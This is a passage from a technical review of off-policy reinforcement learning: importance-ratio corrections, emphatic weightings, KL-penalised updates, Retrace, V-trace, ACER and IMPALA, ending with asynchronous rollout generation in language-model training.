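If every step of the ten-step problem had its own reward, the mean squared weight would be 5.05 for the first reward, 25.5 for the second and about 129 for the third, but the tenth reward would still be weighted by the full product of ten ratios. Weighting rewards separately doesn't help when a language model receives a single reward for its finished response, because that reward depends on every token.

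### Correcting the actions but not the states

A more drastic simplification is to weight each action by its own ratio alone. Yao and colleagues describe this token-wise ratio as the typical choice for language models, because the ratio of the whole response can grow or shrink exponentially with its length. Token-wise weights stay moderate, but they bias the update.

The token's own ratio corrects the choice of that token, but the text before and after it still comes from μ. The update therefore uses prefixes as often as μ generates them, and the reward depends partly on how μ continues after the token. Suppose one token starts an approach that π would complete correctly 90 per cent of the time but μ only 20 per cent. Another token leads to success half the time under either policy. The sampled rewards favour the second token, although π would do better with the first. Yao and colleagues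 note that classical theory still guarantees improvement if the two policies are close enough.

Off-PAC (off-policy actor-critic), which Degris, White and Sutton introduced in 2012, trains a second component, the *critic*, to estimate how much reward would follow if the agent took a given action and then continued with π. The update combines this estimate with the ratio for the current action. If the critic is accurate, this removes the bias from using rewards that followed μ's later actions. The update still weights each state by how often μ visits it.

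Off-PAC's stated goal, the *excursions objective*, uses these weights deliberately. It averages the value of switching to π over the states that μ visits:

$$J_\mu=\sum_s d_\mu(s)\,v_\pi(s),$$

where d_μ(s) is the share of time that μ spends in state s and v_π(s) is the expected future reward from s under π. This suits an agent that learns several skills from one stream of experience and might start any of them midway. It suits a policy that will always run from the beginning less well.

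Even for this objective, Off-PAC's update is not the true gradient. Changing the parameters changes both π's choice in the current state and its later choices, which affect the value of the current one. Off-PAC ignores the second effect, so methods like it are called semi-gradient methods. Its original paper included a theorem to justify the omission, but a later erratum restricted the theorem to policies with separate parameters for every state.

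Imani, Graves and White (2018), in *An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings*, found the missing correction. Their theorem keeps Off-PAC's formula but replaces the state weight d_μ(s) with an *emphatic weighting* m(s):

$$\nabla J_\mu=\sum_s m(s)\sum_a\nabla\pi(a\mid s)\,q_\pi(s,a),$$

$$m(s')=d_\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}m(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

Here q_π(s,a) is the value the critic estimates, P is the probability of moving from one state to the next, and γ is a discount on later rewards. A state's weight is its share of visits under μ plus the weight carried over from earlier states when the agent follows π. A state that μ rarely visits can therefore have a large weight if π would often pass through it. The full theorem also multiplies d_μ by an adjustable *interest* in each state.

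### A near-optimal policy that gets worse

Imani and colleagues built a three-state problem to show the difference. The agent starts in S0, where action a0 leads to S1 and action a1 leads to S2. The episode ends after one more action. The policy's input is the same in S1 and S2, so it has to use the same action probabilities in both. The best action is a0 in S1 and a1 in S2, but the best policy under this constraint takes a0 everywhere.

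The behaviour policy takes a0 a quarter of the time, so it spends 12.5 per cent of its time in S1 and 37.5 per cent in S2. Imani and colleagues started π near the optimum, taking a0 with probability 0.9 in every state, and used exact values instead of a learned critic for both methods. The semi-gradient update moved π away from the optimum until it took a1 in every state, while the emphatic update moved π to the optimum.

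Suppose a0 earns 2 in S1, a1 earns 1 in S2, and every other action earns nothing. Under μ's state weights, the push towards a0 is 0.125 × 2 = 0.25 and the push towards a1 is 0.375 × 1 = 0.375, so the update favours a1. Once the probability of a0 in the shared states drops below a third, S1 is worth less than S2, and a1 starts to become more likely in S0 as well.

With no discounting, the emphatic weights at the starting policy are 0.125 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.575 for S1 and 0.375 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.425 for S2. The pushes become 1.15 towards a0 and 0.425 towards a1. The sampled actions and their values are the same, but a0 now gets more credit because π would usually reach the state where a0 is rewarded.

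The 2018 result came from a simulation. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings*, Graves, Imani and colleagues (2021) later proved that the semi-gradient's stopping points in this problem are suboptimal. Their proof uses a version of the objective that rewards some randomness in the policy.

They also explained why Off-PAC often works well anyway. If a policy is flexible enough for the gradient in every state to reach zero at once, reweighting the states doesn't change that solution. The weighting matters when states share parameters and a change that helps one state hurts another, as with S1 and S2. A language model can distinguish its prefixes, but it uses the same weights for all of them, so it is unclear how far this explanation applies.

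The emphatic weighting also brings back the variance problem. Graves and colleagues estimate the weighting with a running total that they multiply by the latest ratio and the discount at each step. If the goal is to perform well from the start of an episode, they set the interest to 1 at the first step and 0 afterwards. The running total at step t is then the discount to the power t times the product of all earlier ratios. The single-action ratio was supposed to avoid this product.

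Their algorithm can blend the emphatic weights with μ's state weights, or train a function to predict the emphatic weights. Both options reduce variance but add bias. In two classic control problems and one image-based task, the version with predicted weights did at least as well as Off-PAC in every setting.

### Is the ratio necessary?

Exact correction is so noisy that off-policy updates without it are worth considering. Cao and colleagues require only that the average update be zero when π is already the best policy, a condition they call *consistency*. A consistent update may differ from the true gradient whenever π is not the best policy.

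They consider updates that give each rollout τ one weight ω(τ) and subtract a baseline that depends only on the prompt. Under their Proposition 1, which covers text generation, ω must be proportional to the whole-rollout ratio π\*(τ)/μ(τ) when there is no KL penalty, where π\* is the optimal policy. The only exceptions are rollouts whose reward equals the baseline, because their weight has no effect. With a KL penalty, there is one alternative, which is to use a particular baseline.

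The proof tracks how strongly the data pushes each rollout's probability up or down, which is μ(τ) times ω(τ) times the advantage. For a softmax policy, the changes to the next-token logits cancel only if the total push on rollouts through each token is proportional to the policy's probability for that token. Applying this condition at every token makes the push on a whole rollout proportional to π\*(τ). Without a penalty, π\* produces only rollouts with the highest reward. These all have the same advantage, so only the ratio can make the pushes proportional to π\*(τ).

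In the three-action example, π\* always chooses B, so the whole push would have to be on B. Without a ratio or a baseline, the pushes are (0.4, 0.1, 0), which moves probability from B to A.

With a baseline of 0.5, the uncorrected update also fails this requirement, because C's logit keeps falling by 0.05 per step, even though the update leads π to choose B every time. Without a KL penalty, then, an update that fails the requirement can still reach the best policy, but its parameters keep moving afterward.

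### How a KL penalty can replace the ratio

The alternative changes the goal. Training now maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from π to a fixed reference policy π_ref. The best policy for this goal multiplies the reference probability of each response y by exp(R(y)/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Taking logarithms gives

$$R(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=V^*_\beta,$$

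where V\*_β is the same number for every response to a given prompt. Better responses have higher rewards, but π\* has also raised their probabilities further above the reference, and the penalty for this cancels the difference exactly.

If the baseline equals V\*_β, every advantage is zero at the optimum. Their average is then zero under any behaviour policy, so the ratio has nothing to correct. The mean penalised reward of a group of responses also equals V\*_β at the optimum, which makes it a suitable baseline.

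If the current policy (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) is the reference and β is 0.5, the best policy for the penalised goal is about (0.09, 0.89, 0.02). At that policy, each action has a penalised reward of 0.88, and samples from μ produce no average change to it, even though μ chooses A 80 per cent of the time.

This method does not recover the on-policy gradient during training. At the start, π equals the reference, so the penalty has no effect. The on-policy gradient is then (−0.06, +0.14, −0.08), but the unweighted update with the group-mean baseline is (0, +0.05, −0.05). Cao and colleagues show that this update amounts to reducing the variance of the penalised reward among responses to the same prompt. That variance is zero at π\*, so the method can reach π\* without following the on-policy gradient.

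One drawback is that the target policy π\* still chooses A 9 per cent of the time, though a smaller β would reduce that share. The method also requires that an action fully determine the next state. Appending a token does, but a tool or user that responds unpredictably does not, and the penalised rewards are then equal only on average. Finally, μ has to cover the responses that matter. If μ never produces B, zero variance among its samples is not evidence about B.

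### Group-relative REINFORCE without the on-policy assumption

Yao and colleagues use the same equation to reinterpret group-relative REINFORCE, which has no explicit penalty and uses the group's mean reward as its baseline. The usual justification for this update assumes that π generated the responses, but they derive it without that assumption, in three steps.

For each update, they first set a temporary goal of maximising reward minus a KL penalty of strength τ for moving away from the current policy π_t. At the solution, r − τ log(π/π_t) is equal for any two responses to the same prompt. Their loss is the squared difference in this quantity between two responses, summed over all pairs of sampled responses. They can use any set of responses because the equality holds for every pair.

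Finally, they take a single gradient step on this loss, starting at π_t. At that point π/π_t is 1, so its logarithm is zero and the difference within each pair is the difference in rewards. Summing over the pairs weights each response's log-probability gradient by its reward minus the group mean. This is group-relative REINFORCE, up to a constant that sets the step size.

The derivation justifies the form of the update, but it doesn't guarantee which policy training ends at. In Cao and colleagues' method the reference is fixed, so the penalty grows as π moves away from it and eventually balances the reward. Here the reference moves to the current policy after every step, so the penalty is zero whenever the trainer computes the gradient.

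Training can therefore still settle on a worse action that μ takes often, as it did in the variant where A earned 0.9. Yao and colleagues give a similar example. Solving each temporary goal exactly would avoid this, because each solution would multiply each action's probability by exp(r/τ), and the best action would eventually dominate. The error comes from taking only one step towards each goal, because the size of that step for each action depends on how often μ took it.

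Their experiments suggest that the token-wise ratio can matter less than limits on how far the policy moves. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on GSM8K with data that was off-policy to varying degrees. Removing the ratio from a clipped method hardly changed its performance, whereas REINFORCE without clipping collapsed. The clipping took effect once a token's ratio had moved 20 per cent, which may have left little for the ratio to correct.

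### Combining token-wise ratios with a KL penalty

Proposition 1 covers only one weight per rollout, so it leaves open whether separate weights for each token could work. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (Bai, Yao and Zhang, 2026) proves that they can. The paper's update weights each token by its own ratio and subtracts from the reward the KL penalties for that token and all later ones, measured against a reference policy that stays fixed for a round of updates.

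At the optimum for that round, the reward minus these remaining penalties depends only on the text before the token. Weighting by the token's ratio then makes the average gradient of its log-probability zero, as it would be on-policy, so the whole update averages zero. This holds for any baseline that depends only on the preceding text, whereas the unweighted method needs the baseline to have one exact value.

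Bai and colleagues also prove that no other policy has this property, even if the responses come from a mixture of older policies. The proof assumes that those policies cover every relevant continuation and that π can adjust its next-token probabilities independently after each prefix. Away from the optimum, the update can still differ from the true gradient.

The version tested on language models limits the KL penalties and, in some runs, rescales the advantages, so the proof does not fully cover it. When the generating policy changed only once every 64 updates, models with 8 and 32 billion parameters lost much of their accuracy if trained with plain policy gradients and token-wise ratios. Adding the KL penalties prevented these drops.

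With the KL penalties in place, token-wise ratios did better than either no ratios or a single ratio averaged over the response. By contrast, Yao and colleagues found that removing the ratio made almost no difference. The studies used different models and data, and Bai and colleagues had removed clipping, so there may have been more for the ratio to correct.

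## What do Retrace and V-trace keep, and what do they give up?

Off-PAC needs a critic to estimate how much reward would follow if π chose the actions from then on. The critic must also learn from μ's data, and full products of ratios would make its training as noisy as the policy's. Retrace (2016) and V-trace (2018) cap the ratios inside those products. Retrace still learns the correct values for π, though more slowly. V-trace works with a simpler critic, but it learns the values of a policy somewhere between μ and π unless its cap is high enough.

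### Learning values one step at a time

A critic can estimate *action values*, q_π(s, a), as Off-PAC's does, or only *state values*, v_π(s), which don't specify the first action. Q and V are its current estimates of these values. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount γ is usually just below 1.

The critic could wait until the end of an episode and compare its estimate with the total reward. It can also make a comparison after every step, using the reward it has just received plus its own estimate of what comes next. The difference is the *temporal-difference error*:

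$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma\sum_b\pi(b\mid s_{t+1})\,Q(s_{t+1},b)-Q(s_t,a_t).$$

Using an estimate as part of the target in this way is called *bootstrapping*. The sum averages over what π would do next, regardless of what μ did, so a one-step update of Q needs no importance ratio. One-step updates are slow, though. If only the last step of a ten-step episode earns a reward, the critic needs about ten passes through the data before that reward affects its estimate for the first action. Multi-step methods speed this up by also adding the errors from later steps, but those steps depend on μ's choices.

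### Four ways to weight later evidence

Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning*, wrote several multi-step methods in one form. Each replaces the estimate for a first state and action with

$$\mathcal{R}Q(s_0,a_0)=Q(s_0,a_0)+\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,(c_1c_2\cdots c_t)\,\delta_t\Big].$$

The *trace coefficient* c_k sets how much of the later evidence passes back through step k, and the product of the coefficients is the *trace*. The first error always has a weight of 1 because the update concerns an action the agent has already taken.

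The table compares four choices of coefficient in the three-action example, where π is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and μ is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Most of these methods also multiply each coefficient by a decay factor λ between 0 and 1; the table uses λ = 1.

| Method | Coefficient | Value for A, B, C | Average if μ acts | Average if π acts | Guaranteed to converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ratio | π/μ | 0.25, 7, 1 | 1 | 1 | for any μ |
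| Constant | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | only if μ is close to π |
| Tree Backup | π | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.54 | for any μ |
| Retrace | min(1, π/μ) | 0.25, 1, 1 | 0.40 | 1 | for any μ |

Full ratios are correct on average, but their products have very high variance. Munos and colleagues give a rough test for independent coefficients. The variance of each coefficient must stay below 1/γ², or the variance of the whole sum is infinite. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 1.23. In the example, the variance is 4.05 for the full ratio and 0.09 for Retrace's coefficient.

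A constant coefficient avoids this problem and doesn't require the learner to know μ. However, its convergence guarantee holds only if

$$\lambda<\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma\,\varepsilon},$$

where ε is the sum of the absolute differences between π's and μ's action probabilities, in the state where that sum is largest. In the example ε is 1.2, so with γ = 0.9 the guarantee covers only values of λ below about 0.09. That is almost a one-step method.

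Tree Backup, which Precup, Sutton and Singh introduced in 2000, uses π's probability of the action as its coefficient. It also works without knowing μ, and it converges no matter how different the two policies are. But it shrinks the trace even when π chose the actions. In the example, its average on-policy coefficient is 0.54, so about 0.2 per cent of the trace remains after ten steps.

Retrace caps the ratio at 1. When the data is on-policy, every ratio is 1, so all of the evidence from later steps passes back to earlier ones. When μ takes an action more often than π would, as with A, the trace shrinks in proportion. When μ takes an action less often than π would, as with B, the trace stays the same instead of growing sevenfold.

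### Why Retrace still finds the right values

Capping B's ratio at 1 doesn't bias the result against B, because of the way the error δ is built. Suppose the estimates are already correct, so Q equals q_π. After any state and action, the reward plus the discounted value of continuing with π then equals the action's value on average, so the average error is zero. Multiplying the error by 0.25, 1 or 7 leaves its average at zero, provided that the coefficient depends only on what has happened up to that action. The correct values are therefore a fixed point for any such coefficients.

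Whether the estimates reach that point is a separate question, and a rearranged version of the update shows what decides it:

$$\mathcal{R}Q(s_0,a_0)=\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t(c_1\cdots c_t)\Big(r_t+\gamma\sum_b\big(\pi(b)-\mu(b)\,c(b)\big)\,Q(s_{t+1},b)\Big)\Big].$$

At each step, part of the target comes from continuing along μ's data and the rest from the critic's current estimates. For actions A, B and C, Retrace's data shares μ(b)c(b) are (0.2, 0.1, 0.1), and the critic's shares are (0, 0.6, 0). μ takes A and C often enough to cover their probabilities under π, but it takes B too rarely, so the critic's estimate of B supplies the missing 0.6.

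With a constant coefficient of 1, the critic's share is (−0.6, +0.6, 0), so the update subtracts the critic's estimate of A. Negative weights can make errors grow from one pass to the next. If the coefficient stays between zero and the full ratio, as it does in Retrace and Tree Backup, no weight is negative, and Munos and colleagues proved that the weights on the old errors then sum to at most γ. Each pass therefore leaves the largest error at most γ times its previous size.

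Cutting the trace slows learning. Suppose every state offers the same three-way choice and γ is 0.9. A one-step update multiplies the largest error by at most 0.9 per pass, Tree Backup by at most 0.87 and Retrace by at most 0.84. Multi-step learning helps little here because π and μ differ so much. If the actions come from π instead, Retrace removes the whole error in a single average pass, while Tree Backup's factor is still 0.81.

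These results describe average updates to a table with a separate entry for each state and action. Munos and colleagues also proved that the estimates converge to the optimal values when π improves during training. This settled a question that had been open since 1989 about an older method, Watkins' Q(λ). Their proof for average updates assumed pessimistic starting estimates and policies that became steadily greedier, and the version for individual samples required a further technical condition.

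### Retrace on Atari games

In 2016, Munos and colleagues tested the methods on 60 Atari games. They adapted DQN, an agent that learns action values from single replayed steps, to replay sequences of 16 steps. The data was off-policy because the agent's replay memory held older experience.

With λ = 1, Retrace had the highest final score on 30 games, Tree Backup on about half as many, the one-step DQN control on 12 and the constant coefficient on 2. Munos and colleagues also rescaled the scores so that the worst of the four methods on each game received 0 and the best 1. On that scale, Retrace averaged 0.87, Tree Backup 0.82, DQN 0.68 and the constant coefficient 0.04.

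The constant did much better with a smaller λ. At λ = 0.5 it had the highest average of the four, 0.84 against Retrace's 0.51. Its failure at λ = 1 fits the theory, which guarantees convergence only when λ is small enough for the gap between the policies. Munos and colleagues note that the safe value of λ probably differs between problems, whereas Retrace worked well with λ left near 1.

### The two caps in V-trace

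Retrace needs a critic that estimates a value for every action. Many actor-critic agents learn only state values, and *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer et al., 2018) introduced V-trace for these agents. Using state values instead of action values removes the property that protected Retrace from bias.

An action value describes what happens after a given action, so it doesn't matter how often μ takes that action. A state value averages over the actions π would take. Even when V is correct, the error r + γV(s′) − V(s) is positive on average after actions that are better than π's average and negative after worse ones. These errors cancel only if each action counts as often as π would take it. V-trace therefore has to weight the error itself by the ratio π/μ, and capping that ratio changes the value function it converges to.

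The V-trace target for the state at step k is

$$\hat v_k=V(s_k)+\sum_{t\ge k}\gamma^{t-k}\,(c_k\cdots c_{t-1})\,\rho_t\,\big(r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big),$$

$$\rho_t=\min\!\Big(\bar\rho,\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big),\qquad c_t=\min\!\Big(\bar c,\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big).$$

V-trace uses two caps, ρ̄ and c̄, with ρ̄ at least as high as c̄. The weight ρ_t multiplies the error at step t and determines which policy's value the critic learns. The coefficients c control how much of that error reaches earlier states, which affects the speed and noise of learning but not the values the critic converges to. With both caps at 1 and the three-way choice in every state, an error three steps later passes back with an average trace of only 0.4³, or 0.064.

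Separate caps are useful because the c coefficients multiply together along the episode, while each error has only one ρ. The cap on c has to be tight to keep the variance from growing exponentially with episode length, but ρ̄ can be higher.

### Whose value does the critic learn?

Espeholt and colleagues proved that the critic settles on the value of the policy

$$\pi_{\bar\rho}(a\mid s)=\frac{\min\big(\bar\rho\,\mu(a\mid s),\,\pi(a\mid s)\big)}{\sum_b\min\big(\bar\rho\,\mu(b\mid s),\,\pi(b\mid s)\big)}.$$

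The numerator is the total weight on action a. μ takes this action with probability μ(a), and each time the error is multiplied by min(ρ̄, π(a)/μ(a)), so the total weight is the smaller of ρ̄μ(a) and π(a). Dividing by the sum over all actions turns these weights into probabilities.

With a cap of 1, the weights in the three-action example are (0.2, 0.1, 0.1), and dividing by their sum gives the policy (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The rewards are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, so this policy has a value of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5, while π has a value of 0.8.

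| Cap ρ̄ | Policy whose value the critic learns | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or lower | (0.80, 0.10, 0.10), which is μ | 0.50 |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.50 |
| 2 | (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) | 0.60 |
| 4 | (0.29, 0.57, 0.14) | 0.71 |
| 7 or higher | (0.20, 0.70, 0.10), which is π | 0.80 |

Only B's ratio exceeds 1, so all the bias comes from undercounting B. Raising the cap to 7 removes the bias but restores the noise of the uncapped ratio.

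An error in a state's value also changes the credit that earlier actions receive. Suppose an earlier action leads to this three-way choice, while an alternative ends the episode with a guaranteed reward of 0.7. The three-way choice is worth 0.8 under π, so it is the better option. With a cap of 1 or 2, V-trace learns a value of 0.5 or 0.6 and reinforces the alternative instead. With a cap of 4, it learns a value of 0.71, which is just high enough to rank the two options correctly. Retrace would learn the correct value of 0.8, because it averages separate action values using π's own probabilities.

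The bias is small when μ is a recent copy of π, because most ratios are then close to 1. If the data is fully on-policy and both caps are at least 1, V-trace reduces to the ordinary multi-step target.

### What the cap does to the policy update

V-trace also supplies the update for the policy, which changes the parameters in the direction

$$\rho_t\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big(r_t+\gamma\hat v_{t+1}-V(s_t)\big).$$

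The reward plus the next state's target, r_t + γv̂_{t+1}, estimates the value of the action, and V(s_t) is the baseline. Espeholt and colleagues don't use the current state's target for this estimate because it already contains ρ_t, and using it would apply the weight twice.

The single three-way choice has no next state, so the update is ρ(r − b)∇log π. With a cap of 1, the three actions have total weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, compared with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 under π.

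| Update | Expected logit change (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| On-policy, any baseline | (−0.06, +0.14, −0.08) |
| Cap of 1, no baseline | (+0.06, −0.04, −0.02) |
| Cap of 1, baseline 0.5 (the critic's own value) | (0, +0.05, −0.05) |

Without a baseline, the capped update lowers the logit of B, the best action, and raises A's. The cap removes 0.6 of B's weight of 0.7. As with tokens that a generator never samples, the missing weight acts as if its reward were exactly the baseline. With a baseline of zero, B's apparent reward is therefore the average of 1 on a weight of 0.1 and 0 on a weight of 0.6, which is 0.14 and less than A's reward of 0.5. With a baseline of 0.5, B's apparent reward is 0.57, just above A's.

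The critic's value of 0.5 is wrong for π, but it works well as a baseline here because it is the average reward under the capped weights, which makes the weighted advantages sum to zero. Each action's expected logit change is then its own weight times its own advantage, with no added term from the other actions. In a single-decision problem with a fully trained V-trace critic, the best action's logit therefore never falls on average. It can still rise too little, as B's does here, increasing by 0.05, about a third of the on-policy increase.

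This protection doesn't extend to longer problems, where the estimated value of an action includes the value of later states. In the example with the certain reward of 0.7, the baseline cannot correct the order of the two options because only one of their estimates is biased.

### Putting back what the cap removes

ACER (actor-critic with experience replay), an agent that preceded V-trace, adds a second term to replace the missing weight. Wang, Bapst and colleagues (2016), in *Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay*, split the ratio-weighted policy gradient into two parts:

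$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[\min(c,w)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\,(Q^{\text{ret}}-V)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\Big(\frac{w(a)-c}{w(a)}\Big)_{\!+}\nabla\log\pi(a)\,(Q(a)-V)\Big].$$

Here w is the full ratio π/μ, c is the cap, and the plus sign means negative values count as zero. The first part uses sampled actions with capped ratios, and Q^ret is Retrace's estimate of the action's value. The second part covers only actions whose ratio exceeds the cap. It averages over π's action probabilities and takes each action's value from the critic, so it doesn't use μ's samples.

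In the example with a cap of 1, the second part applies only to B. B's factor is (7 − 1)/7, and multiplying it by 0.7, π's probability of B, gives the missing 0.6. If the critic correctly values B at 1, the two parts add up to the on-policy update, (−0.06, +0.14, −0.08), and the baseline is neutral again.

If the critic is wrong, the error enters the update through that 0.6. When the critic values B at q, the expected change to B's logit is −0.04 + 0.18q, so the logit still falls if q is below about 0.22. Plain truncation is the special case in which q equals the baseline, because the second part is then zero. The cap determines how much the update relies on samples and how much on the critic. With an infinite cap, the update uses only ratio-weighted samples, and with a cap of zero, it uses only the critic's estimates.

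Wang and colleagues call the correction unbiased, which is true if the critic's action values are exact. Even then, the result matches Off-PAC's update, which weights states by how often μ visits them. It does not match the full gradient of expected reward.

ACER also limits how far each update can move the policy away from a running average of its past versions. Wang and colleagues reported that it nearly matched the best replay-based Q-learning agents of the time on 57 Atari games. It also needed much less experience than A3C, a widely used on-policy actor-critic method. *The Reactor* (2017) presented another agent that combined replay with Retrace and trained on parallel copies of the environment.

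### IMPALA's comparison of corrections

Espeholt and colleagues developed V-trace for a system called IMPALA. Many *actors* each copy the latest policy, run it for a fixed number of steps, and send the states, actions, rewards and action probabilities to a central *learner*. The learner doesn't wait for the actors, so the data it receives may come from a policy that is several updates old. The fastest version processed 250,000 game frames per second.

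To test how much the correction mattered, Espeholt and colleagues compared four versions on five tasks from DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments. The first had no correction. The second, ε-correction, added a constant of 0.000001 to prevent numerical problems in the logarithm of π's probability. The third, one-step importance sampling, multiplied each advantage in the policy update by the current action's capped ratio but trained the critic without correction. The fourth was V-trace. All ratios were capped at 1.

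Each cell in the table gives a version's final score without replay, then with replay, averaged over the best three of 24 settings. In the replay runs, half of every batch came from a store of older experience.

| Task | No correction | ε-correction | One-step ratio | V-trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water maze | 40.3 / 35.0 | 44.2 / 30.4 | 51.8 / 54.7 | 46.8 / 47.1 |
| Keys and doors | 29.1 / 21.1 | 27.3 / 30.2 | 35.9 / 34.4 | 32.9 / 35.8 |
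| Laser tag | 5.0 / 2.8 | 4.3 / 3.9 | 25.4 / 26.4 | 31.3 / 34.5 |
| Goal locations | 94.9 / 85.0 | 107.7 / 101.5 | 215.8 / 204.8 | 229.2 / 250.8 |
| Seek and avoid | 16.1 / 11.2 | 41.5 / 37.6 | 43.7 / 41.6 | 43.8 / 46.9 |

Most of the benefit came from the ratio in the policy update. Without replay, adding it raised the laser-tag score from 5.0 to 25.4, and also correcting the critic raised it to 31.3. On the goal-location task, the same two steps raised the score from 94.9 to 215.8 and then to 229.2. When the data was only slightly old, V-trace and the one-step ratio scored close to each other overall, and the one-step ratio was ahead on two tasks.

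Correcting the critic mattered more when the learner replayed old data. With replay, V-trace improved on all five tasks and the uncorrected version got worse on all five. The one-step version improved on two and got worse on three, but it was still the best method on the water maze.

The seek-and-avoid task suggests that part of the damage was numerical. Without replay, the tiny constant alone raised the score from 16.1 to 41.5, close to V-trace's 43.8, but it barely changed the laser tag score. One likely reason for the gain is that the log-probability gradient can become very large when π now gives almost no probability to an action that is still in the data.

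Espeholt and colleagues also tried caps of 10 and 100 for ρ̄, but a cap of 1 worked best, even though it has the largest bias of the three. In these tasks, reducing noise apparently mattered more than having a more accurate target. The agents were game-playing agents from 2018, and at least half of each batch was recent, so the result doesn't show that a cap of 1 is best for much older data. Researchers later used capped ratios in language-model training too.

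*Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay* (Schmitt, Hessel and Simonyan, 2020) examined V-trace with a large replay store and recommended mixing in on-policy data. The three-action example shows why this helps. If half the data comes from μ and half from π, a cap of 1 gives the actions total weights of (0.2, 0.4, 0.1). The critic's learned value rises from 0.5 to 0.71, and even without a baseline, B's logit now rises by 0.05. Schmitt and colleagues also restricted learning to a *trust region*, a limit on how much the policies may differ, so that agents could learn from one another's experience.

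### Can a trace recover after a cut?

Retrace's coefficients never exceed 1, so its traces never grow. Suppose a rollout in the three-action problem contains A and then B. The full ratios are 0.25 and 7, and their product is 1.75, so π is more likely than μ to produce this pair. Retrace caps the second ratio at 1, which leaves the trace at 0.25. Evidence after these two steps then gets one-seventh of the weight that the full ratios would give it.

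*Trajectory-Aware Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Daley, White and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a tightrope example. To earn a reward, an agent must choose the correct one of two actions at each of n steps, and any mistake ends the episode. The behaviour policy chooses at random. The current policy takes the action with the higher estimated value with probability 1 − ε, and at k of the steps that action is the wrong one.

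For a successful episode, the full ratio is (2 − 2ε)^(n−k) × (2ε)^k, while Retrace's trace is (2ε)^k. With ten steps, two wrong preferences and ε = 0.1, the full ratio is about 4.4 and Retrace's trace is 0.04. The current policy is over four times as likely to succeed as the random one, but almost none of the evidence from the success reaches the first action. V-trace has the same limitation when both of its caps are 1.

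Their answer is to make each cut depend on the whole trace so far. One such rule, *Recursive Retrace*, was already a suggestion in Munos and colleagues' 2016 paper. It caps the running product instead of each ratio:

$$\beta_t=\lambda\min(1,\;\beta_{t-1}w_t),$$

where β_t is the trace after step t and w_t is that step's full ratio. With λ = 1, drawing A reduces the trace to 0.25, and drawing B next would raise it to 1.75, so the cap sets it to 1. The trace has recovered from the earlier cut.

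Daley and colleagues proved that a trace rule converges to the correct action values if β_t never exceeds β_{t−1}w_t. Under this condition, a trace that has shrunk can grow again, but one that has reached zero stays there. If π always takes the highest-valued action, a single exploratory action has a ratio of zero and brings the trace to zero. The proof also covers policies that improve during training, and it doesn't need the pessimistic starting estimates or steadily greedier policies that Retrace's convergence theorem for average updates assumed.

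A simpler rule, which caps the full product of ratios at 1, can violate this condition. If B comes first and A second, the full product is 7 and then 1.75, so the capped trace is 1 both times. But A's ratio is 0.25, so the condition allows a trace of at most 0.25 after the second step. The target therefore includes the critic's estimate for A with a weight of 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, before discounting. The same kind of negative weight made the constant coefficient unsafe. Daley and colleagues found a problem with one state and two actions in which the capped product can make the estimates diverge from some starting values. Keeping every trace at or below the full product is therefore not enough to guarantee convergence, because the order of the cuts also matters.

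They also proposed *recency-bounded importance sampling*, with the rule β_t = min(λ^t, β_{t−1}w_t). It is identical to Recursive Retrace when λ = 1. For smaller λ, it caps the trace at λ^t, which declines over time, whereas Recursive Retrace multiplies the trace by λ at every step. Recency-bounded traces are never smaller than Retrace's.

In a small grid world where one early turn determines whether the path is short or long, this rule reached a higher peak performance than Retrace, Recursive Retrace or the capped product, averaged over 1,000 trials. Three other grid layouts gave similar results. Every method learned fastest at some λ below 1. Retrace's performance fell less than the others' as λ approached 1, probably because it cuts traces more. Longer traces also bring back some of the noise that the caps were meant to remove. Daley and colleagues tested only small problems with a separate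 value for each state and action, and left neural networks to later work.

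## How do language models come to be trained on another policy's tokens, and how is that corrected?

IMPALA's actors kept playing while its learner updated the network, so the learner trained on data from a slightly older version of the network. Many language-model systems now use the same arrangement, because generating responses takes most of the time in each training step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of about 70 per cent, 85 per cent and, for very long outputs, over 90 per cent. Those figures are for synchronous training, where the trainer waits for every response in the batch and machines that finish early sit idle until the slowest response is done. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by running generation and training at the same time.

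### One response's path through the system

Suppose a generation worker starts a 1,000-token response with version 10 of the weights, recording each token's log-probability and the version that produced it. After 600 tokens, the trainer sends out version 12. The worker can finish the response with the old weights or switch to the new ones. AReaL, an asynchronous system from 2025, switches. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how AReaL interrupts the worker, discards the stored intermediate results for the text so far, recomputes them with the new weights and continues. In this example, the last 400 tokens come from version 12. The finished response then waits in a pool until the trainer draws it at version 15.

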